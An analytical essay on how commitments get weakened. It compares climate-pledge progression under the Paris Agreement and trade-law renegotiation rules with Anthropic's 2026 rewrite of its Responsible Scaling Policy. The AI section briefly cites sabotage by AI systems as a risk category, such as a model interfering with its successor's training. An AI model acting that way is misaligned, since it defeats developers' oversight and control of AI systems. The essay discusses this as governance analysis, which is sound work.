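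If its economy grows 6.5 percent a year, India could emit 32 percent more in 2035 than in 2030. The increase would have been 27 percent if emissions per unit of GDP had kept falling at the earlier pace.

India's emissions will probably not grow that fast. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate targets, estimates in *2035 NDC* that existing policies will cut India's emissions intensity by 54 to 59 percent by 2035. For the same GDP, emissions would be roughly 13 to 23 percent lower than the pledge allows. India will also probably reach 60 percent non-fossil capacity by 2030, according to Climate Action Tracker's *India already on track to meet new 2035 target*. These two targets therefore require little or nothing beyond what India is already doing.

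*Rethinking India's climate plan through equity, delivery and intent*, a 2026 commentary in Mongabay India, defends India's pledge. It argues that critics judge all countries against a common temperature goal and ignore differences in development, past emissions and access to finance. India has also met earlier targets despite receiving too little financial and technological support.

The equity argument is a good reason not to expect India to make the same cuts as a rich country. It is a weaker defence on progression, which compares India's new pledge with its previous one. India's record of delivery also weakens this defence, since a country that regularly beats its targets could have set higher ones. It is hard to call a 47 percent target India's "highest possible ambition" if existing policies will achieve at least 54 percent.

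### Reference points and accounting boundaries

According to the Maryland study, China and the EU have used the same freedom in different ways. China pledged in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, a pledge that Dawn also reported. A higher peak makes this target easier to meet. A 10 percent cut would leave 12.6 billion tonnes if emissions peaked at 14 billion, but 13.5 billion if they peaked at 15 billion. Still, a cut from a peak requires total emissions to fall, whereas India can meet its intensity target while its emissions rise.

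For the EU, the study points to accounting boundaries, which determine what a target counts. Suppose a country that once emitted 100 units promises to cut its emissions by 50 percent. It later raises the promise to 55 percent but starts subtracting from its emissions the 10 units of carbon that its forests absorb. It can now emit 55 units instead of 50, even though its headline target is higher. Counting emission cuts that a country pays for abroad can have a similar effect.

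A government can loosen a pledge without changing the percentage by raising the baseline. If a country promises to cut emissions by 40 percent from 2 billion tonnes, it may emit 1.2 billion. If it later revises its base-year emissions to 2.5 billion, the same 40 percent allows 1.5 billion. The revision may be justified, since countries often improve their estimates of emissions from forests and farming, but the government could keep the original limit by raising its target to 52 percent. A country that promises a cut from a forecast of its future emissions can also loosen its pledge by raising the forecast.

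The study recommends that the technical part of the global stocktake compare the absolute emissions that each party's successive pledges allow. This would expose cases where a party had revised its baseline or slowed the pace at which its emissions would decline. The emissions allowed by an intensity target depend on economic growth, so reviewers would still have to use judgement, either choosing a growth rate or testing several, as the study does. Governments would also have to relax the stocktake's ban on singling out individual parties.

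### Late pledges

Most governments submitted their 2035 pledges late. From the 24 that Voigt and colleagues counted at the February 2025 deadline, the number rose slowly over the next 21 months:

| Date | Parties that had submitted a new pledge |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 24 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| August 2026 | 154 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The last figure comes from the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), prepared by the presidency of the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments there failed to agree on a "pact".

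In July 2026 the Paris Agreement's compliance committee found that 45 parties still had no new pledge, though Oman published one soon afterwards. Twelve had not answered the committee's repeated questions about the delay, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). The committee invited them to its September meeting to discuss their difficulties.

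Most parties eventually submitted a pledge, but the delays suggest that the five-year cycle puts only moderate pressure on governments. Late submissions also make the pledges harder to add up, because analysts have to guess what the remaining countries will promise.

### What the new pledges would do to emissions and warming

The UNFCCC secretariat's latest synthesis covers the 154 pledges received by August 2026, from countries that produce 71 percent of global emissions. If countries carry out these pledges, emissions in 2035 will be about 6 percent lower than in 2019, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The cut would be 9 percent if countries also met their conditional targets, which typically depend on outside support. Limiting warming to 2°C would take a cut of about 37 percent, and limiting it to 1.5°C would take about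 60 percent.

A year earlier, the UN had estimated a cut of 10 percent. That estimate included the United States, which has since left the agreement, and used modelled figures for the many countries that had not yet submitted a pledge. The drop to 6 percent therefore does not mean that governments weakened their pledges.

A better comparison is with the previous round. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* examined 168 earlier pledges and projected that emissions in 2030 would be close to their 2019 level. The new pledges would bring emissions 6 to 9 percent below that level in 2035. This is some progress, although the two reports cover different groups of countries. Very little of it will come before 2030. By September 2025, only 13 countries, with less than 1 percent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*.

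The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives a larger figure, expecting the new pledges to cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent by 2035, according to its summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019. The same level in 2035 is therefore a larger percentage cut.

UNEP also estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if countries fully carry out their pledges. Its projections, from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026), improved in 2025 and then worsened:

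| Year of UNEP report | Warming if countries meet their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Even the 2025 improvement of about 0.3°C in projected warming owed little to new pledges. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of it to changes in its methods and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C, which leaves roughly 0.1°C for everything else, including the new pledges.

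The pledge round also left Climate Action Tracker's main estimate unchanged. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and says that overall progress has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". The projection that also counts governments' long-term targets fell from 2.2°C to 2.1°C, but those targets are the furthest from being tested.

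Climate Action Tracker's method helps explain how targets can rise without changing its projection. When a country's target is weaker than what its current policies would achieve, the group bases its projection on the policies instead. Raising such a target leaves the projection unchanged if current policies would still beat the new one. India's increase from 45 to 47 percent is an example.

### Whether the ratchet made a difference

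Pledges have progressed, at least in the sense that the new round promises somewhat lower emissions than the previous one. There is stronger evidence that emissions are now lower than forecasters expected before the Paris Agreement. According to the draft text from Antalya, some projections before 2015 put warming at more than 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their plans. UNEP reports that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago.

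Emissions have not clearly begun to fall. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost the same as in 2024. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

It is much harder to show that the expectation of progression caused any of this. In 2025, UNEP credited the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering temperature projections and encouraging renewable energy, policies and targets, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Torres Gunfaus, Deprez and Kauffmann (2025) make a fuller case in *Paris+10 diagnosis*, arguing that the agreement brought almost every country into the same system, gave governments and businesses a common long-term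 direction, and created domestic political pressure. Their institute, IDDRI, advised the French hosts of the 2015 negotiations and helped develop the idea of repeated pledge rounds, so they are well informed but have a stake in the agreement. They acknowledge that near-universal commitments have not led to consistent action within countries.

UNEP's finding that climate policies reduce emissions supports part of this argument. If pledges led governments to adopt those policies, the pledges helped reduce emissions. But governments also adopt climate policies for other reasons, such as cleaner air, energy security or building up new industries. And the Paris Agreement includes a temperature goal, regular reporting and climate finance as well as the expectation of progression, so evidence that the agreement as a whole helped does not show that this expectation did.

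The best evidence against the ratchet is that a round of new pledges barely changed the outlook. Targets also seem to have little influence in many of the countries that are meeting them. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, wrote in a summary of UNEP's report that countries on track for their pledges typically have targets "much weaker than where current trends would put emissions". A target that a country would have beaten anyway cannot explain why its emissions are lower than expected. Cheaper solar panels and batteries are a more likely explanation.

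A supporter could reply that without the ratchet, some governments might have lowered their targets in the past few years, for reasons such as the American withdrawal and a wider political backlash against climate policy. India's pledge offers a little support for this, since the government raised all three headline numbers when it could have left some of them unchanged. The expectation of progression may therefore discourage governments from openly lowering their targets, even if it does little to produce larger cuts. But no available study separates the ratchet's effect from those of technology and domestic politics.

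The ratchet could also weaken pledges, because a government that expects each pledge to become the minimum for the next has a reason to promise less than it can deliver. India pledged a 47 percent cut in emissions intensity for 2035, so it could promise 50 percent for 2040 and still claim progression, which it could not do if it had pledged 54 percent.

India's targets fit this account. Eco-Business' *India sets new targets to cut emissions intensity, increase renewables share* calls them "cautious and deliberately conservative". But the government might have chosen the same numbers without a ratchet, because it was unsure how fast the economy would grow or how much foreign finance it would receive, or because it wanted to avoid the embarrassment of missing a target. The gap between India's pledge and its likely performance shows that the government left itself plenty of room, but it doesn't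 show whether the ratchet was the reason.

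## Whether to charge for weakening or forbid it

If India pledged cautiously because it could not lower its target later, it might have pledged more under a rule that allowed this in return for compensation. But such a rule might also have led more countries to weaken their pledges. Lawyers and economists have a theory of when to charge for a change and when to forbid it, although they first developed it for land, accidents and pollution.

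### Consent, payment and prohibition

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the right without the holder's consent, but must pay a value set by a court or another public body. If a right is inalienable, the holder may not sell it. The same house can fall under all three rules. An ordinary buyer needs the owner's consent, a government can take the house to build a road if it pays compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

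Under a property rule, nobody has to estimate what the right is worth, but the rule can fail when many people hold a share. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn land with 1,000 owners into a park. The park is worth $10 million to the townspeople, and the owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so a sale could benefit everyone. But each owner has a reason to hold out for part of the extra $2 million. If enough of them ask for more than $10,000, the total price exceeds $10 million and the town gives up. Under a liability rule, a public body would set the price and nobody could hold out. But it might set the wrong price, because it may not be able to tell whether an owner who asks for $12,000 is bluffing or deeply attached to the land.

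Schwartz and Sykes (2002) describe the same problem in trade in *The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System*. The WTO had 144 members when they wrote, and because of most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment, a country that needed consent to withdraw a concession might have to compensate dozens of them. They argue that Article XXVIII avoids this with a liability rule, which lets trading partners withdraw only substantially equivalent concessions in response and so keeps the country's loss close to theirs.

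The ratchets on foreign investment are closer to a property rule, since a government that wants its old restriction back needs the other parties to agree to amend its list. The Paris Agreement's expectation of progression, if it binds at all, is closer to inalienability, because no country can buy permission from the others to submit a weaker pledge.

### A withdrawal worth 50

If a country gains 50 by withdrawing a concession and its trading partners lose 30, the withdrawal produces a net gain of 20. If the partners lose 70 instead, it produces a net loss of 20.

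| Rule | Partners lose 30 | Partners lose 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Free amendment | Country withdraws, joint gain of 20 | Country withdraws, joint loss of 20 |
| Payment equal to the loss | Country withdraws and pays 30, joint gain of 20 | Country keeps its promise |
| Consent, with easy bargaining | Country withdraws and pays between 30 and 50, joint gain of 20 | Country keeps its promise |
| Consent, with hold-outs | Country may keep its promise and forgo the joint gain | Country keeps its promise |
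| Prohibition | Country keeps its promise and forgoes the joint gain | Country keeps its promise |

Payment gives the better result in both cases if someone measures the loss correctly, while prohibition does so only when the partners lose 70. Requiring the partners' consent works as well as payment if bargaining is easy. But if three partners each lose 10 and each demands 20, the total price of 60 is more than the country would gain, so it keeps its promise even though everyone would be better off if the promise changed.

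An error in measuring the partners' loss changes the country's decision only if it moves the price across 50, the country's gain from withdrawing before it pays compensation. If the true loss is 30 and the estimate is 40, the country still withdraws, and its partners receive 10 more than they lost. If the estimate is 60, the country keeps its promise, and the joint gain of 20 from withdrawing is lost. If the true loss is 70 and the estimate is 40, the country withdraws and gains 10, while its partners lose 30 after the payment.

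Small errors in estimating the loss do limited harm. An estimate that is off by 10 can change the decision only when the gain and the loss are within 10 of each other, so a wrong decision leaves the parties worse off by at most 10 in total. But estimates of trade losses can be much further off, as the two sides' figures in the Antigua gambling dispute showed.

The example also assumes that the partners receive whatever the country pays, which isn't true of retaliation. A retaliatory tariff might cost the withdrawing country 30 but be worth only 10 to its partners, because their own consumers pay more for imports. The country would then be 20 better off and its partners 20 worse off, so the joint gain would be zero. Compensation through lower duties on other products is less likely to waste the gain. *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Staiger, 2009) therefore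 treats the choice between property and liability rules as dependent on economic conditions and the costs of bargaining.

Schwartz and Sykes's numbers measure political support for the governments involved, such as votes and campaign contributions, because they see trade agreements as bargains between politicians. Producers have more influence on politicians than consumers do, so a tariff increase worth 50 to a government could still make its country poorer. Political support would be an even worse measure of the harm from a weaker climate pledge, since many of the people harmed live abroad or are not yet born.

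### Whether a way out leads to deeper promises

A rule for withdrawing promises also affects what governments promise. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that governments reach agreements more easily and cooperate more if they can temporarily escape their obligations at a cost.

In the model, two countries set tariffs over many periods. Each gains in the short run by raising its own tariff while the other keeps to the agreement, but both do worse if both raise tariffs. Political pressure for protection varies unpredictably from period to period. An escape clause lets a government under severe pressure raise its tariff for a period, pay a penalty and return to the agreement. Without the clause, that government breaks the agreement and cooperation ends.

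The size of the penalty is crucial. Suppose raising the tariff is worth 5 to a government in a normal year and 50 in a bad one, and the government would pay up to 40 to remain in the agreement:

- With a penalty of 3, it uses the clause every year and the agreement achieves little.
- With a penalty of 30, it keeps its promise in normal years and pays in bad ones.
- With a penalty of 45, it leaves in the first bad year, just as it would without an escape clause.

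An escape clause may also make the first agreement easier to reach. Governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for a long time, and a way out makes the terms less final.

The argument assumes that the two countries are identical and so agree on the best penalty. A government that industries can easily influence would want a lower one. The argument also assumes that each government can see whether the other has paid, and that the agreement's rules do not affect political pressure. But an industry may lobby harder when it knows that the government has a lawful way to help. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* argues that treating this pressure as fixed misses important effects of both tariff ceilings and escape clauses.

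Rosendorff and Milner also describe temporary escape, in which a government that pays for a tariff increase shows that it intends to return to its promise. A government that withdraws a concession under Article XXVIII has no such intention.

There is good evidence that governments use an exit less often when they must compensate for it. They invoked the GATT's emergency clause, which carried a duty to compensate, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping rules, which require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 to about the mid-1990s. In the trade round that ended in 1994, governments reduced the penalty for using the emergency clause by removing the right to retaliate during the first three years of a measure.

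It is harder to show that escape clauses lead governments to make deeper commitments. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with anti-dumping laws were more likely to join the WTO, promised lower maximum tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. They adjusted for the possibility that countries planning to open their markets adopt such laws first. This supports allowing flexibility, but not charging for it, because a government using anti-dumping rules owes its partners no compensation.

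Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, examined 587 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Agreements that opened markets further also had more flexibility provisions, and attached more conditions to their use. But they suspect that the deep commitments usually came first, and that threatened industries then demanded the flexibility provisions. If so, these provisions may have helped governments get ambitious agreements past domestic opponents, but did not prompt governments to seek such agreements.

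If governments can profit from paying to withdraw promises, we might expect them to do it often. Pelc (2010) raises a similar puzzle in *Eluding efficiency*. A breach is efficient when a country gains more by breaking a promise than its partners lose, and Pelc asks why such breaches are not more common at the WTO. This may be partly because governments have cheaper options, including imposing anti-dumping duties and making promises loose enough that they never need to withdraw them.

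### Promising less than one delivers

Tariff overhang is the gap between a bound tariff and the lower duty a country actually charges. In *Tariff binding and overhang*, Beshkar, Bond and Rho (2015) found that across 108 WTO members in 2007, the average bound tariff was 28.9 percent and the average applied tariff was 8.8 percent.

| Duty charged in 2007 | Share of tariff lines | Share of imports |
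|---|---|---|
| Below the bound tariff | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| At the bound tariff | 15.3% | 50.9% |
| Above the bound tariff | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| No bound tariff | 29.1% | 14.1% |

Overhang was common, but about half of imports entered under tariffs already at their ceiling. The United States, the EU and Japan had almost no overhang. In the median country, only 5 percent of tariff lines were at the ceiling, so the government could raise most of its duties without asking or compensating anyone.

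Beshkar and colleagues explain the difference by market size. When a large importer raises a tariff, foreign exporters may have to cut their prices to keep selling there, so its partners have good reason to insist on a low ceiling, or bound tariff. A small importer has little effect on world prices, so its freedom to raise tariffs harms others less. Consistent with this, a country's bound tariff on a product tends to be lower when it buys a larger share of world imports of that product. Politically unstable countries have higher bound tariffs, which suggests that governments keep more room to raise tariffs when they are less sure what pressure they will face.

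Negotiating rules may also have contributed. As *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO* explains, developed countries agreed in the 1960s not to expect equal concessions from developing ones. Many developing countries were therefore under less pressure to promise low tariffs, whatever rates they actually expected to charge.

A high ceiling still has some value. Beshkar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that it encourages firms to start exporting, because it limits the worst case. An exporter paying 9 percent under a ceiling of 29 percent risks the duty tripling, but not rising to 100 percent.

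Overhang is evidence that governments make cautious first commitments even when they can weaken them later by offering compensation. Governments could have promised to keep duties at or below about 9 percent and compensated their trading partners for any later increase, but many chose a high ceiling so that they could raise duties below it without compensation. The incentive to be cautious should be stronger under a prohibition. A government that expects to need a 30 percent duty once in twenty years would have to set its ceiling at 30 percent if it could never raise the ceiling. If it could raise the ceiling by offering compensation, it might accept one of 15 percent.

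### Objections to payment and to ratchets

A payment rule deters a wasteful withdrawal only if the partners can make the country pay. Suppose the partners that would lose 70 are small and buy little from the withdrawing country. Even if they withdrew every concession they had made to it, the country might lose only 5, so it would go ahead. Small countries had a similar problem with breaches under the old GATT. Members authorised retaliation only once, when they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American grain in response to American limits on dairy products. The Netherlands had permission for seven years but never used it, and the United States did not change its policy.

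Members gave negotiating rights to the exporter most dependent on a product and agreed to review after five years whether this had shifted rights towards small and medium-sized exporters. However, having the right to negotiate does not give a country more concessions to withdraw.

Schwartz and Sykes reply that governments keep most trade promises even without formal sanctions. Governments negotiate with each other constantly, so a reputation for unreliability hurts them. Opposition to a tariff cut also tends to fade as the protected industry shrinks, while companies that use the cheaper imports start to defend the cut. This reply is weaker for Article XXVIII, because a country that follows a lawful procedure may lose little of its reputation. Small countries would benefit more from a rule requiring compensation before a withdrawal, which the WTO's services agreement imposes when an affected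 member asks for arbitration.

Compensation may also go to companies that weren't harmed. If a country raises its bicycle duty and compensates Vietnam with a lower duty on cameras, Vietnam's bicycle makers lose sales and its camera makers gain them. Retaliation can do even less for those harmed. The American duty on light trucks did nothing for poultry farmers. In the park example, by contrast, the landowners themselves receive the money.

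Under Schwartz and Sykes's theory, this does not matter much, because the parties to the bargain are governments and the Vietnamese government can recover the support it lost. Compensation also discourages wasteful withdrawals whoever receives it, because the withdrawing country still has to provide it. But neither point helps the bicycle makers and their workers. Their government could use some of the gains to help them, though Article XXVIII does not require it to.

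Others worry that charging for weakening a promise makes it seem acceptable. Trade lawyers have debated a similar question about breaches. John Jackson, a leading scholar of the WTO, argued in 1997 that a country that refuses to comply with a ruling is still violating international law, even if it pays compensation or accepts retaliation. Under WTO rules, both are "temporary" and neither is preferable to full compliance. Schwartz and Sykes concede that the text gives Jackson reasonable support, but they point out that a country can continue a violation indefinitely if it compensates or accepts retaliation. They argue that members would have set a higher penalty if they had wanted to make compliance mandatory.

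Jackson's reading of the text is more convincing, since a rule can forbid something even if the penalty is too small to prevent it. But Article XXVIII makes withdrawal lawful, so the only worry there is that governments will come to treat their promises lightly. There have been few renegotiations since 1995, which suggests that this has not happened on a large scale, although overhang may also partly explain why there have been so few.

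The objection is stronger when a promise protects people who have no part in the negotiation. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a ban can be better than a price when a sale harms many outsiders and nobody can value the harm in an acceptably objective way, or when the harm is so large that no buyer would pay for it. A weaker climate pledge fits the first case, since governments have no agreed way to value the harm it does to people in other countries. This supports a general rule against weakening climate pledges, but the rule would need an exception for emergencies, since a country at war might gain more from a weaker target than others would lose.

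The main objection to a ratchet is that it penalizes those who make ambitious promises early. Suppose two similar countries could each cut emissions by 50 percent, but one pledges 50 percent and the other 30 percent. In the next round, the cautious country can raise its pledge to 35 percent and claim progression, while the ambitious one must go beyond 50. The standard of "highest possible ambition" should prevent this, but each government judges its own pledge.

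A compensation rule also puts countries that promise early at a disadvantage. A country that promised a maximum duty of 10 percent must compensate its trading partners to raise it to 20, while one that charges 10 percent under a ceiling of 40 can make the same increase without compensating anyone. But the first country can at least raise its duty if it provides compensation, and it may have received concessions from others in return for its low ceiling, which countries normally don't get for a climate pledge.

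The trade system also lets members demand more from countries that join late. Countries that were not GATT members by the end of 1994 had to negotiate their entry to the WTO with its existing members, and Beshkar and colleagues found that these countries' bound tariffs are lower than those of comparable original members. A country can join the Paris Agreement with whatever pledge it chooses, so other governments have no similar opportunity to press it for more.

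### How the trade and climate devices compare

The sanctions in the table apply when a government weakens its commitment without the agreement of the other parties.

| Device | Baseline | Judge | Beneficiary | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff withdrawal under Article XXVIII | The bound tariff | The negotiating governments, with WTO dispute settlement if they disagree about the rules | All exporters of the product, but only countries with recognised interests can respond | Partners may withdraw substantially equivalent concessions |
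| Services withdrawal under GATS Article XXI | The commitment in the country's schedule | Arbitrators, if an affected member asks | Foreign service companies, through their governments | After arbitration, the country must compensate before it withdraws, or face equivalent withdrawals |
| Ratchet on listed investment laws | The law immediately before the amendment | Arbitrators | Foreign investors, many of whom can bring claims themselves | Damages, while the promise stays in force |
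| CAFTA-DR labour clauses | The country's own labour laws | A panel, for failure to enforce the laws | Workers and competing companies, but only governments can bring a case | A fine for persistent failure to enforce the laws, but none for weakening them |
| EU-UK rebalancing | The other side's current standards | Arbitrators, if the other side asks | Companies competing with those under lower standards | Proportionate measures, such as a tariff |
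| Progression under the Paris Agreement | The party's current NDC | The party itself, though national courts may apply their own law | People nearly everywhere, none of whom has a claim under the agreement | None under the agreement beyond criticism by others |

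## How AI developers have amended their safety frameworks

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It withdrew some of its most demanding promises, kept its existing protections and added new duties to report on risk. The change resembles a compensated renegotiation, except that nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

### Changes before 2026

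Anthropic had already amended the policy three times. The first version, from September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. One round of tests finished three days late, and in October 2024 version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that it extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

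Version 2.0 also replaced several specific requirements with general ones. The old policy set aside 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's capabilities, while the new one required testers to match the effort they would expect from an attacker. This change is much harder to assess than a move from three months to six, because matching an attacker's effort could take more or less than the old 1 percent.

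In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reduced the range of potential model thieves that the company's security had to stop. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to trick a model into helping them. It called the change minor and listed no new commitment alongside it.

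A December 2025 study that scored companies' safety frameworks found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic did publish its reasons for the changes described above, so readers can at least dispute them.

### What version 3.0 withdrew, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) dropped that language and divided the old promises into those Anthropic will carry out whatever its rivals do and those it now only recommends to the whole industry.

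| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards are inadequate | Promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals |
| Security against theft by states | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended for the industry |
| Proof of safety for models that automate AI research | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A "strong argument", recommended for the industry at a higher threshold |
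| Existing protections | In force | Still in force, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, with an assessment of overall risk |
| Plans | Broad standards for future models, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

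The existing protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, include controls against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust" as its first set, which works like a standstill. It also promises "equally or more robust measures over time", which a reader could take as a ratchet. The difference would matter if Anthropic strengthened its filters and later wanted to return to the original level, because a standstill would allow this and a ratchet would not.

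Version 3.0 weakened much of what Anthropic had promised to do for more dangerous models, but it did not remove or weaken any protection in use in February 2026. Whether it counts as backsliding therefore depends on whether the baseline is Anthropic's promises or its practice. Under Article XXVIII, the baseline would be the promises, as it is for the EU's steel quota.

Anthropic also changed the list of risks. It added sabotage by AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor. It removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with cyber operations, which had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy does not explain these removals, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

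### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one developer cannot control the overall risk. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious one could no longer do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

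The other argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold that required an affirmative case, which was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. The rewrite then replaced that threshold with a higher one.

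The dates fit two accounts of Anthropic's decision to withdraw the promise. A critic could say that the company withdrew it just as it was about to become burdensome. Anthropic could answer that a threshold nobody can measure leads to bad decisions whenever it applies, and that it published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though the policy did not require one.

Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 of the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

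This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. He had been pushing for the change for about a year.

The escape clause already covered careless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used the clause when needed. Williams and Freund think this would have been worse than dropping the promise openly. Relying on the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the risk, even if it added a lot.

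The rewrite changed the policy's substance by reversing its default. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that calls for the stronger security and cannot find out how well its rivals protect their models. Under the old policy, it had to have that security unless it could show that a rival was careless. Now it needs that security only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is clearly ahead of them. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the default will apply in many cases.

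### Whether the new promises make up for the old ones

Williams and Freund, of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively. They became more positive after studying it, and now think that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap "help compensate for the changes".

They defend the Risk Reports by arguing that models can be dangerous before release, and the reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. No other leading developer does this in a structured way. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must approve any report whose reasoning depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create. The Roadmap replaces distant standards that Anthropic had never properly defined with near-term goals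 that outsiders can check.

They also list several reasons for concern. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Williams and Freund worry most about the loss of the pause. A company that stopped work on a model would strongly signal that it took the danger seriously, and this might prompt governments to act. If the company instead reported that the risk was unacceptably high but defended releasing the model, that would probably not have the same effect.

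The disagreement is partly about how much the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund are less troubled than other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. By that measure, the public lost little. But this measure rewards a company for being unreliable, because the less people believe its promise, the less it has to offer when it withdraws it. The panel in the poultry dispute instead asked what exporters could reasonably have expected. By that standard, the many people who expected Anthropic to pause lost a good deal more, because the company had not corrected them.

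The additions may also be worth less than they appear, because Anthropic already owed some of them. It had been publishing separate reports on capabilities and safeguards since 2024, and when it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised sabotage reports for all clearly more capable models. Williams and Freund also find that the content of the Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect developers to provide. Such promises have some value, but less than new concessions would, as with the American offer on warehousing after the gambling dispute.

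Readers of a Risk Report also learn how much risk they face, but unlike a pause, the report reduces that risk only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic hopes that governments will. Karnofsky, however, thinks that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", which weakens the case for treating information as a substitute for a limit. Williams and Freund instead conclude from the same remark that Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules.

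The additions partly compensate for the loss. They make it easier to see and criticise what Anthropic is doing, but they do little for someone who valued the old policy because it might have stopped a dangerous model.

A negotiating partner could have asked Anthropic for more. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They think these promises would have been a relatively small burden. Under Article XXVIII, Vietnam could hold out for a better offer on bicycles and withdraw concessions if it did not get one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company therefore chose what to withdraw and what to add, and decided that the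 exchange was good enough.

Outsiders got no advance warning either. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, but Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The new text expressly allows changes to be published on the day they take effect.

Other companies' responses may change how the exchange is judged. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund fear that some will drop their own promises to pause without adding anything comparable.

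### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | It will delay work as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
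| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay work until it can |
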